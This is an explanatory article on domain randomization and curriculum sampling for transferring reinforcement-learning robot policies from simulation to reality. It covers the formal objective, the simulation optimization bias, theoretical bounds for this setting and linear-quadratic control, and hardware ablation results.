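# Domain randomization and curriculum sampling in reinforcement learning: how they make agents robust, and what they cost

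## What is domain randomization, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Domain randomization trains a robot controller or other artificial agent in many versions of a simulated environment, each with randomly chosen friction, masses, delays, colours or wall layout. The aim is for the agent to work in a real environment that nobody has modelled exactly. The method is used mainly in robotics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits it with contributing to dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing.

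### Trial and error in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step, the agent observes all or part of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. An episode is a run of these steps from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward in a hundred steps. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the average return.

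In *CAD2RL*, for example, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) taught a small quadrotor to fly along corridors without hitting anything. It observed a single colour image from one camera and chose one cell from a 41 × 41 grid over that image, where each cell represented a direction to fly in at constant speed. The reward rose with the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to a maximum of 1. A collision gave zero reward and ended the episode.

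Running that training on a real drone would be impractical, because the drone has to crash to learn what leads to crashes, and its batteries last only a short time. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that learning usually takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could mean thousands of hours on hardware. The problem predates deep learning. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) cited an experiment in which a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across needed 65 hours of real running time to learn simple obstacle avoidance.

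In a simulator, crashes damage nothing, training can run faster than real time, and current software can simulate thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. A simulator can also return a robot to an earlier state. Sadeghi and Levine did this with their drone to try all 1,681 possible actions from the same state, which no physical experiment could do.

### The reality gap

A policy that does well in a simulator may do badly on a real robot because the two environments differ. This difference is called the reality gap. Real parts wear, and real gears have backlash, a little free play in which the motor turns but the joint does not. Many simulators apply a motor's full torque as soon as the policy commands it, while a real motor lags and the link between computer and robot adds further delay. A battery's voltage also sags under load, which reduces the available torque. Muratore, Ramos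 and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often underestimate friction, so the policy sends commands too weak to get the robot moving at all.

Training makes the simulator's errors more harmful, because the learning algorithm reinforces any behaviour that earns a high return, including behaviour that exploits those errors. If a flaw in the physics engine lets a simulated hand hold an object that would slip in reality, a policy that relies on the flaw will score well in simulation but fail on the real hand.

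Engineers can make a simulator more accurate through system identification, which means measuring the real machine and tuning the simulator's settings to match. Tobin and colleagues call this process time-consuming and error-prone, and even a well-tuned simulator leaves some physics out. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, a mismatch between two environments, from the performance gap, the difference between the returns a given policy earns in the two. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, provided the policy does not depend on the details in which the environments differ. Domain randomization is an attempt to produce such a policy.

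How well domain randomization can work depends on the kind of mismatch the policy meets. Jakobi traced all problems with simulations to two failings. Simulations model only a finite set of real-world features, and they model those features inaccurately. Both failings cause unmodelled variation, but they need different treatment.

- **A known parameter with an unknown value.** The simulator has a friction coefficient, and nobody knows what the coefficient of the real floor will be. The designer can train the policy on a range of values wide enough to include the real one.
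- **An effect without a parameter.** The simulator treats gears as perfectly rigid, so no setting of its existing parameters reproduces backlash exactly. There is nothing to randomize. The designer can add backlash to the simulator, or hope that variation in other things makes the policy tolerant of this one too.

Whether an effect counts as missing or as an unknown value depends on the simulator. For example, control delay is a missing effect if simulated motors respond instantly, but it becomes an unknown value once a programmer adds a delay setting.

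### Context, and what the training maximizes

An environment parameter is any quantity that the designer can set in the simulator before or during an episode. The values in force during an episode are its context. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the formal framework in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, with websites rather than robots in mind. A visitor's age, device and location influence how they react to a page, but the site often has no data on any of them.

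Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. A contextual Markov decision process adds a set of contexts $C$ and assigns to each context $c$ in it a decision process of its own:

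$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \left(S,\; A,\; p^c(y \mid x, a),\; r^c(x),\; \pi_0^c\right)$$

Here $p^c(y \mid x, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ leads to state $y$, $r^c$ is the reward function, and $\pi_0^c$ is the distribution of starting states. The superscript $c$ marks what may change with the context. The sets of states and actions are the same in every context. In the general set-up of Hallak and colleagues, the environment picks a context at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. It can pick in any way, including at random or adversarially. They focus on the case where the learner cannot see the context.

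One could instead treat friction as part of the state. Hallak and colleagues advise against this for quantities that never change within an episode, because the state space then splits into parts with no path between them, and what the agent learns in one part no longer transfers easily to the others.

Domain randomization needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution $p(c)$ over contexts, which the designer chooses and which in the basic method stays fixed for the whole of training. The goal, in the form that Muratore and colleagues give it (with $c$ for their symbol $\xi$), is to find the policy weights $\theta$ that maximize

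$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)} \left[\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \theta, c)} \left[\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r_c(s_t, a_t) \right] \right]$$

Here $r_c(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at time step $t$ under context $c$, which in this version depends on the action $a_t$ as well as the state $s_t$. The factor $\gamma^t$ is the discount, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, so the sum is the discounted return. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The inner expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the return over the trajectories that the policy might produce in context $c$, since both the policy and the environment may involve chance. The outer expectation averages over contexts, weighted by their probability under $p(c)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning in a single environment uses the same objective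 without the outer average.

Because the objective is an average, a good result in one context can offset a bad result in another. Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and one policy earns 6 in each while another earns 14 in the first and 0 in the second. The second policy scores higher on the objective, 7 to 6, although it fails half the time. The formula represents the real environment only through $p(c)$, the designer's guess.

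In an invented example, a designer trains a robot to walk across a floor, with friction ranging from 0.4 to 1.0, a payload of up to 3 kg and a motor delay of up to 40 milliseconds. At the start of each episode, the program draws one value from each range, say 0.55, 2.1 kg and 12 milliseconds, and puts the simulated robot in a starting pose. These values stay fixed until the robot falls or time runs out. At each step, the policy receives the joint angles and speeds and returns motor commands, and the simulator computes the next state. Other copies of the simulator run the same policy at the same time with different draws. The learning algorithm pools these episodes, adjusts $\theta$ to make actions that led to high returns more likely, and begins again with new draws.

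The policy in this example never receives the numbers 0.55, 2.1 and 12, so it is called context-blind. A context-aware policy takes the context, or an estimate of it, as an additional input. After training, the designer runs the policy on the real robot without further learning, which is called zero-shot transfer.

### What varies, and how often

Visual randomization changes what the agent's camera shows. For every training image, Tobin and colleagues randomized the number and shape of stray objects on a table, the textures of the table, floor and robot, the lights, and the camera's position and angle. They moved the camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box and turned it by up to 0.1 radians in each direction. They used flat colours, gradients and checkerboards rather than realistic textures. Dynamics randomization changes what the agent's actions do by varying masses, friction, inertia, motor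 efficiency or delay. Many designers also vary the layout, such as the terrain under a walking robot or the furniture in a corridor.

Visual and dynamics randomization require different responses from a policy. Changing a cup's colour doesn't change the movement needed to push it, so the policy can ignore colour. A full cup, however, needs a harder push than an empty one, and no single push suits both, so the policy must either find a compromise that works tolerably for each or correct itself as it goes. Realism also seems to matter more for dynamics. According to a 2021 review by Muratore and colleagues, colour patterns that occur on no real object have made object detectors more robust, but no research up to then had suggested any benefit from physically impossible dynamics such as negative masses, which can make a simulation numerically unstable.

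Most designers draw the context once per episode. Muratore and colleagues find no rigorous theoretical justification for this, but they give a practical reason. If the simulator drew new side lengths for a stack of cubes at every time step, the cubes would end up floating apart or overlapping, and correcting this would produce movement that no force had caused. The simulator can redraw sensor and motor noise at every step, because real sensors and motors are noisy from moment to moment. Some designers also push the robot with random forces at every step, for instance to imitate gusts of wind on a drone.

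Jakobi's stronger argument for drawing parameters between episodes came from controllers that failed on a real robot. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with no noise, with noise matching the level measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. The realistic level gave very good agreement between simulation and reality. At twice that level, some controllers came to use the additional noise, so they did well in simulation but failed badly on the robot. Controllers can depend on noise that is present in every trial, even though it is random. Jakobi concluded that the noise level should change from one trial to the next, along with everything else the simulation might have wrong.

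### Where the idea came from

That conclusion became part of the "radical envelope of noise" hypothesis, which Jakobi published in 1997 and which outlines most of domain randomization. He divided a simulation into aspects that have a basis in reality and filling, which is there only because the program needs some value. The designer should vary the filling so widely that a controller can succeed only by ignoring it, and vary the realistic aspects slightly, so that the controller tolerates errors in them. Jakobi argued that a simulation varied in this way could be crude. One of his tests was a T-shaped maze in which the robot passed a lamp on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation had no junction and instead moved the robot abruptly from one straight corridor into the middle of another. Where this differed from a real T-maze, it gave the sensors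 readings that varied at random from trial to trial. Corridor width varied between 13 and 23 cm, and the length of the first corridor between 40 and 60 cm. The program consisted of two look-up tables and about 300 lines of code, and Jakobi reported that controllers that did reliably well in it were very robust on the real robot. He also noted that with too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

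Jakobi produced his controllers by artificial evolution. Sadeghi and Levine brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2016, with a drone policy trained only in simulated corridors with random textures, lighting and furniture. It flew in real buildings, though with some collisions. The name "domain randomization" took hold a year later with a paper by Tobin and colleagues, who hoped that with enough variety in the simulator, the network might treat the real world as "just another variation". They trained their network on labelled images to estimate the positions of objects on a table, rather than to learn a policy, and its estimates were accurate enough for a robot arm to grasp the objects. They also cited earlier work that randomized dynamics, including a robot that learned in simulation to pivot a tool in its gripper under random friction and action delays, and then did so in reality.

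### Curriculum sampling, and three costs

Curriculum sampling replaces the fixed distribution $p(c)$ with one that changes during training based on the agent's measured performance. Training may start in a single environment and expand to others as the policy improves, as in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019).

This kind of robustness has three drawbacks. First, the designer must know in advance what may vary and by how much. According to *Self-Paced Context Evaluation for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a designer who doesn't know which environments the agent will face can easily choose variation that is too small to help or so large that the agent cannot learn the task. Second, training requires a lot of simulation, and Muratore and colleagues warn that the computation needed to estimate the average over contexts grows exponentially with the number of randomized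 parameters. Third, the deployed agent is never told which environment it is in. As a result, according to Biedenkapp (2026) in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has to learn behaviour that works well on average but is often not the best available in a particular environment.

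## Why would training in many simulated worlds prepare an agent for one it has never seen?

Randomization changes which policy earns the highest return in training. For example, a hypothetical robot might learn two ways of crossing a floor. A "fast" policy earns a return of 10 if the friction coefficient is within 0.05 of 0.5; otherwise the robot falls and earns 0. A "steady" policy earns 7 at any friction between 0.3 and 0.8. Training in a single simulator with friction at 0.5 favors the fast policy, which earns 10 rather than 7. If friction is instead drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.8, the fast policy succeeds in only a fifth of episodes, because the band from 0.45 to 0.55 is a fifth of the range. Its average return drops to 2 while the steady policy still earns 7, so training selects the steady policy. On a real floor with friction 0.62, the steady policy would also earn 7, while the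 fast policy would earn 0.

If the real friction is 0.5, the steady policy earns 3 less than the fast one would have. The training range also has to be wide enough to favor the steady policy. Over a range of width $w$ that contains the whole band, the fast policy averages $1/w$, so the steady policy wins only if $w$ is greater than about 0.14. A designer who randomized friction from 0.45 to 0.58 would still get the fast policy, with an average of 7.7, and the robot would fall at 0.62. In this example, neither policy has a guaranteed return at a friction of 0.9.

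### Less reward for exploiting one simulator

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, describe a policy that worked in a single deterministic simulator but failed on the real machine. The policy controlled a cart-pole, a motorized cart on a short track with a pendulum hinged to it, and had to swing the pendulum from hanging to upright. On the real cart, it changed the motor voltage across almost the full range between −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped as it reversed, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. The simulator modeled friction that grows with speed but not wheel slip, so violent reversals carried little penalty there.

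A policy trained in one simulator sometimes does work on hardware. Xu and Tran trained a separate policy, also in a single simulator, to keep the pendulum upright once it was there. It worked on the hardware and recovered from taps that moved the pendulum up to about 14 degrees from upright. They attribute this to a sufficiently accurate model.

Even if every simulator is a fair sample of what the agent may meet, a policy optimized on only a few of them will tend to look better than it is. Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. Let $J(\theta, c)$ be a policy's expected return in context $c$. The objective $J(\theta)$ averages this over the whole distribution $p(c)$, but training can only use a sample of $n$ contexts, so it maximizes the sample average

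$$\hat{J}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, c_i)$$

The bias is the expected score of the best policy on the sample, minus the best score that any policy can achieve over the whole distribution:

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\geq\; 0$$

The bias cannot be negative. Let $\theta^\star$ be the best policy over the whole distribution. On any sample, the highest score is at least the score of $\theta^\star$, since $\theta^\star$ is one of the candidates. Averaged over all possible samples, the score of $\theta^\star$ equals its true value $J(\theta^\star)$, so the average highest score is at least $J(\theta^\star)$, a case of Jensen's inequality. The optimizer picks its policy based on the draws, so it favours policies that those draws happen to suit.

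Suppose the robot in the friction example can learn a fast policy for any friction value, and each fast policy earns 10 when the actual friction is within 0.05 of that value and 0 otherwise. No fast policy averages more than 2 over the range from 0.3 to 0.8, so the best achievable score is the steady policy's 7.

- **One draw.** Some fast policy always fits it and scores 10. The bias is 3, and the policy that training selects averages at most 2 over the range.
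- **Two draws.** A single fast policy fits both if they lie within 0.1 of each other, which happens 36% of the time. Otherwise the steady policy scores higher, 7 to 5. The expected best score is 8.08, a bias of 1.08.
- **Three draws.** The chance that one fast policy fits all three is 10.4%, and the bias falls to 0.31.

Muratore and his co-authors prove that the expected best score on a sample of $n$ contexts never rises as $n$ grows. A policy's average score over $n+1$ contexts equals the mean of the $n+1$ averages that each leave out one context. A single policy cannot score higher on any of these averages than a policy optimized for that average.

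One algorithm decides when to stop training by checking whether a policy has overfitted to its simulators. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then continues training copies of it on fresh sets. If the copies do much better on their new sets than the candidate does, the candidate has overfitted, and the algorithm starts again with more simulators. The policies were tested on a plate that tilts to centre a ball and on a cart-pole. Those trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the cart-pole. Policies trained in randomized simulators transferred to the hardware in most cases.

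Sampling more simulators removes only the error that comes from sampling. It does not correct a flaw that all the simulators share, because a policy that exploits the flaw earns a high return in every episode. Muratore and colleagues therefore assume that the training distribution covers the target environment, but they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real machine. All their policies showed a larger reality gap on the cart-pole than on the ball-balancer, which they attribute to unmodelled effects between the cart-pole's rack and a worn plastic gear.

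### Coverage

Randomization also gives the agent experience close to whatever it will meet. A neural network's output for an unfamiliar input depends on what it learned from similar ones. An agent that has practised at friction coefficients of 0.60 and 0.65 will probably cope at 0.62, if the best action changes gradually in between. Where contact is involved, the best action can change abruptly. If a foot grips at 0.62 but slides at 0.60, the agent needs different movements at each value, and practice at one may teach it the wrong movements for the other.

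Training needs to cover combinations of parameter values as well as each parameter's range, because the real environment is a combination of values. A robot might meet a slippery floor, a heavy payload and a slow motor all at once. If the ranges of ten parameters are each split into a lower and an upper half, there are 1,024 combinations, and independent draws produce each one in about one episode in a thousand.

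The context also affects which states the agent visits. On a slippery floor, a walking robot slides into poses that never occur on carpet, and it has to learn to recover from them. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make a related point about imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert's recorded actions. If the expert visits entirely different states in the new environment, even unlimited recordings from the old one cannot determine what to do there. Goel et al. propose a policy that stops when its training no longer supports a reliable choice. They write that existing approaches to changed environments, including domain randomization, typically are heuristic, rely on strong assumptions about the change, or need access to the new environment.

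There is a trade-off between coverage and performance, as with the steady policy. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) call high variability crucial for regularizing an agent's behaviour, which means discouraging it from fitting details too closely. They also warn that excessive variability produces overly conservative policies.

### Noise in place of missing physics

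Neither of these effects directly addresses physics that the simulator leaves out. Designers often hope that random sensor and motor noise, or random pushes, will stand in for the missing physics.

Gear backlash, for instance, leaves the real joint slightly away from where a simulator with rigid gears would put it at the end of each time step. A random push in simulation has a similar immediate effect, and a policy that has learned to recover from pushes has also learned to check the joint's position and correct it, whatever caused the error.

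The substitution works less well for errors that persist. A missing effect often pushes the same way at every step, while independent noise mostly cancels out. If nothing corrects it, a constant error of 1 mm per step adds up to 100 mm after 100 steps. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm typically add up to only about 10 mm, because their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. A policy could therefore cope with the noise and still fail against the constant error. Designers can cover more of these cases by also choosing some random offsets or forces at the start of each episode and holding them constant throughout, which fits Jakobi's advice to vary the noise level between trials.

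If the designer knows what the simulation is missing, a direct fix may be better than randomization. Xu and Tran put a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes, between the policy and the cart's motor, and they call it critical for protecting their equipment. Their final swing-up policy combined this filter with randomization over gradually widening ranges.

### A guarantee if the real environment is among the simulators

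The first theoretical analysis of domain randomization for transfer without real data comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. Their model is a contextual Markov decision process with $M$ equally likely contexts, here called simulators, which differ only in their transition probabilities. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, and the agent cannot see the context. The real environment $\mathcal{M}^*$ is one of the $M$ simulators. Chen and colleagues measure success by the gap

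$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the best expected return that any policy could earn there. The gap thus compares two policies in one environment, whereas the performance gap of the previous section compares one policy in two environments. The largest possible gap is $H$, one unit of reward per step.

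The analysis also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average return over all $M$ simulators, and that the agent can undo its mistakes. This second assumption means that for any two states in a simulator, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second in at most $D$ steps on average. Chen and colleagues prove the following upper bounds, where $O(\cdot)$ omits a constant factor.

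| Set of simulators | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Finite, and any two differ clearly somewhere | $O\!\left(D M^3 \log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)\,/\,\delta^4\right)$ |
| Finite, possibly with near-duplicates | $O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$ |
| Infinite, but smooth around the real environment | $O\!\left(D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H \mathcal{N})}\,/\,p_\epsilon + L\epsilon\right)$ |

In the first row, $S$ is the number of states, and any two simulators have some state and action at which their next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$ in total. Under this condition, the gap grows only with the logarithm of the episode length, because the agent can identify its environment and act optimally from then on. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025), which is mainly about distributions fitted to real data, later reduced the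 dependence on $M$ and $H$ in this case from $M^3\log^3(MH)$ to $M^3\log(MH)$.

Near-duplicate simulators may be impossible to tell apart, and the bound in the second row grows with $\sqrt{H}$. An episode four times as long roughly doubles the bound, which halves the bound on the loss per step. Chen and colleagues show that no policy can avoid this growth in general, since for any policy there is a set of simulators, one of them the real environment, in which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. Doubling the number of simulators multiplies the upper bound by about 2.8 but this lower bound by only 1.4, so the gap could grow much more slowly with the number of simulators than the upper bound suggests.

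The third row covers parameters such as friction that can take any value in a range. Here $p_\epsilon$ is the probability that a random draw lands within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real environment, and $L$ limits how fast the policy's return changes with that distance. Both $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complicated the set of simulators is. The first term is divided by $p_\epsilon$, so it grows as the randomization widens. Suppose a draw counts as close only if each parameter falls in a window covering a tenth of its range. With one parameter, $p_\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the first term grows tenfold, and with three independent parameters the term grows a thousandfold. If there are too many simulators and the smoothness condition fails, the gap can be proportional to $H$, so the policy loses a fixed amount at every step however long it runs.

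#### Where the factor $M$ comes from

The proof never has to work out what the trained policy does. It constructs another policy, $\hat{\pi}$, whose gap is at most $C$ in every simulator. For clearly different simulators, $\hat{\pi}$ goes to the states where they differ most, rules out candidates until one is left, and then acts optimally for that one. Since the trained policy $\pi_{DR}$ has the highest average return, its average gap cannot be larger than that of $\hat{\pi}$:

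$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{Gap}_m(\pi_{DR}) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{Gap}_m(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; C$$

No gap is negative, so the gap in any one simulator, including the real one, is at most $MC$. The factor $M$ accounts for the worst case that averaging permits, in which the trained policy is perfect in $M-1$ simulators and has a gap of $MC$ in the real environment.

#### Why the policy needs a memory

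The bounds apply to policies that can use everything observed and done since the episode began. Suppose an agent faces two buttons and a display that never changes. In one world, each press of button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. (Chen and colleagues let only the transitions differ, but note that their results extend easily to rewards.) An agent without memory has to press A with the same probability in both worlds, so in at least one of them it loses, on average, at least half the available reward, or 500 over 1,000 steps. An agent that remembers its last press and reward can try A once, then stay with A if it was rewarded and switch to B if not, losing at most 1. Memory lets the agent infer the context as it acts, and Chen and colleagues consider both memory and randomization critical to their guarantee.

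#### How far this is from a real robot

The most important assumption is that the real environment is one of the simulators. This may be reasonable for an unknown friction coefficient, but it is false if the real robot has backlash and every simulator has rigid gears. If the set of simulators is infinite, the ones sampled in training need only come close to the real environment, but the set must still contain it.

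The other assumptions are also demanding. A robot that breaks a wheel cannot return to its earlier state, so Xu and Tran's cart violates the condition that mistakes can be undone. Without that condition, the gap can be proportional to $H$. Chen and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, but motor voltages vary continuously. They also assume a perfect optimizer, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee. Muratore and colleagues had to add a correction to their algorithm because the policies it trained for comparison were only locally optimal.

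The bounds are very loose for any realistic episode. With $D = 10$ and 100 simulators that may include near-duplicates, and if the constant omitted from the bound is 1, the bound falls below the worst possible gap, $H$, only after about 2.6 billion steps. At 100 decisions per second, this would take ten months of continuous operation. The theorem describes how the gap grows with $H$ and $M$, but it gives no useful estimate of the gap for a robot that runs for a minute.

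### Sharper results for linear systems

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, obtain more precise results for a much simpler class of problems with continuous states and actions. The system follows

$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + B U_t + W_t$$

where $X_t$ is the state, $U_t$ the control input and $W_t$ random noise. The controller applies $U_t = K X_t$ for some fixed matrix $K$. Its cost is a long-run average that penalizes squared deviations of the state from zero and squared control inputs. If the designer knows the matrices $A$ and $B$, there is a standard formula for the best $K$. Here the designer does not know them, and runs $N$ experiments on the real system with random inputs to estimate them.

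"Sample efficient" in the title therefore refers to experiments on the real system, not to the amount of simulation used in training. The experiments yield a best estimate of $A$ and $B$ and an ellipsoid of plausible values around it. Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways of choosing $K$ from these. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimizes the excess cost in the worst plausible system. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid.

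| Method | Leading term of excess cost | Factor in the burn-in |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\text{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | $\lVert P \rVert^{10}$ |
| Robust control | $d\,\lVert HF^{-1} \rVert / N$ | the larger of $\lVert P \rVert^{4}$ and $1/r^2$ |
| Domain randomization | $\text{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | $\lVert P \rVert^{11}\max(\lVert B \rVert, 1)^{16}$ |

The excess cost is the controller's cost on the real system minus the lowest possible cost. The leading term dominates once $N$ is large. The matrix $H$ measures how much errors in the parameters raise the cost, $F$ measures how much information the experiments provide about the parameters, and $d$ is the number of unknown parameters. The burn-in is a number of experiments sufficient for the bound to hold. It depends on $P$, a matrix that is large for systems whose control cost is high. For robust control, it also depends on $r$, which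 describes how far the parameters can move before no single controller of a certain kind stabilizes all the resulting systems.

Domain randomization thus has the same leading term as certainty equivalence, and earlier work proved that no method can improve on that term by more than a constant factor. The bound for robust control is weaker. If $HF^{-1}$ is diagonal with entries 5, 1 and 1, the trace $\text{tr}(HF^{-1})$ is their sum, 7, while robust control's term is three times the largest entry, 15. Fujinami and colleagues improved the best known rate for robust control from $1/\sqrt{N}$ to $1/N$, and they suspect but have not proved that the remaining difference is unavoidable.

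With little data, certainty equivalence can fail badly. In one example, the state is a single number that grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step without control. The designer estimates the factor as 1.01, and the controller that is optimal for that estimate lowers the factor by only 0.0424. The state then grows by a factor of 1.0076 at each step and doubles about every 92 steps. Robust control avoids this if its set of plausible values for the uncontrolled factor contains 1.05 and lies between 0.3 and 1.8.

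In simulations, domain randomization appeared to have the same advantage, though the theory does not confirm it. Both domain randomization and robust control stabilized a three-dimensional linear system after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, and domain randomization later overtook robust control. On a simulated pendulum, which is nonlinear, domain randomization again did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce. This advantage might be expected because a controller that leaves an appreciable share of the sampled systems unstable has an infinite average cost, whereas in the friction example a fall carries a limited penalty that good results elsewhere can offset. But the proven burn-in for domain randomization is longer than for certainty equivalence, because Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out a controller that has a low average cost but a very high cost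 near the real system.

Their result also concerns a much narrower form of randomization than roboticists use, in which the sampled region shrinks as experiments accumulate. Their general bound contains a term proportional to the variance of the sampling distribution, so with a fixed range, such as friction from 0.3 to 0.8, the bound would eventually stop improving no matter how many experiments the designer ran. The bound also holds only if the sampled region is very small. In the example with the factor 1.05, the formula for the permitted diameter gives about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, although a single controller can stabilize every system from 0.3 to 1.8.

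The experiments come before deployment, so most of the information about the system is already in $K$ and the controller needs no memory. Finding $K$ is a separate problem, and Fujinami and colleagues had no proof that their gradient method converges. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives convergence results for a different algorithm, which keeps the system stable and lowers the average cost over the sampled systems at every iteration. Reaching the best controller at a guaranteed rate requires a further condition on the shape of the cost function, and nonlinear systems are left to future work. None of these results covers a deep network that controls a walking robot from camera images.

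Like Chen and colleagues, Fujinami and colleagues assume that the real system belongs to the family they sample from. But they consider robustness to a wrong model a key reason domain randomization succeeds in robotics, and they leave the theory of it to future work.

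## How well has it worked on real robots?

Researchers test what domain randomization contributes on hardware by training the same system with and without it, then running both versions on the real robot. This is called an ablation. A success after randomized training is weaker evidence on its own, because the robot might have succeeded without randomization. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and they show the clearest benefit where a network has to interpret camera images.

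### Finding objects in camera images

Tobin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight simple shapes, including a cone, a cube and a pyramid. They tested the detectors on 480 webcam images of a real table, 60 for each shape: 20 with the shape alone, 20 with other objects nearby and 20 with the shape partly hidden. The detectors' position estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Using two of the best detectors, a robot arm picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered scenes.

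Their ablation removed elements of the randomization one at a time. Removing stray objects from the training images raised the average error on real images with such objects from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Fixing the simulated camera in place raised the error for a shape on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Removing random image noise made almost no difference. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply if the images contained fewer than 1,000 different texturings of the scene.

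OpenAI tested a network trained without randomization in its 2019 Rubik's cube project. The network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras, and OpenAI checked the estimates on real images against a motion-capture system. OpenAI trained each version three times and reported the best of the three.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, simulated | Position error, real |
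|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 6.52° | 7.81° | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm |
| Not randomized | 3.95° | 128.83° | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |

In simulation, the unrandomized network judged orientation better than the randomized one. On real images, its orientation estimates were about as bad as random guesses, which would be wrong by about 126 degrees on average. Nobody could have predicted this failure from its simulation results.

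Neither experiment tested a policy. Researchers can get some indication of how well a policy will transfer, without using a robot, by testing it on scenes that look unlike the training scenes. *VLK* (2026) does this in simulation with a walking humanoid. Under changed lighting and camera positions, success was 41% without visual randomization, 87% with random lighting alone and 90% with visual randomization. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) tests a humanoid that opens doors, using unfamiliar materials and lighting. Success was 5–20% without visual randomization and about 66–70% with varied lighting and plain random colours of the kind Tobin and colleagues used. Replacing the plain colours with realistic materials raised it to 81–86%.

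### Pushing a puck and walking on two legs

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized masses, friction, delays and other physical parameters instead of images. A robot arm had to push a puck across a table to a target, and an attempt succeeded if the puck finished within 7 cm of the target. Peng and colleagues made little effort to match the simulator to the arm, and the same commands moved the real and simulated joints quite differently.

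One study compared a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, with two types of memoryless network. One type received only the current state, and the other also received the last eight states and actions. The simulated tests used random dynamics for every policy.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomized | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
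| Memoryless with eight past steps, randomized | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Memoryless, randomized | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Memoryless, not randomized | 0.51 | 0.0 | 10 |

The only policy trained without randomization had no memory, so the effect of randomization is the difference between its success rate of 0.0 and the 0.67 of the randomized policy without memory. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference, even with so few trials. If the two policies were equally good, a difference as large as 8 successes in 12 against 0 in 10 would occur in fewer than two comparisons in a thousand. The evidence that recurrent memory works better than a list of past steps is weaker. If those two policies were equally good, the recurrent one would still lead by at least as much as it did in roughly one comparison in ten.

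Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck. The packet reduced friction, and its contents changed the puck's contact with the table in ways the simulator did not represent. The recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of trials, which is some evidence that it could tolerate unmodelled variation.

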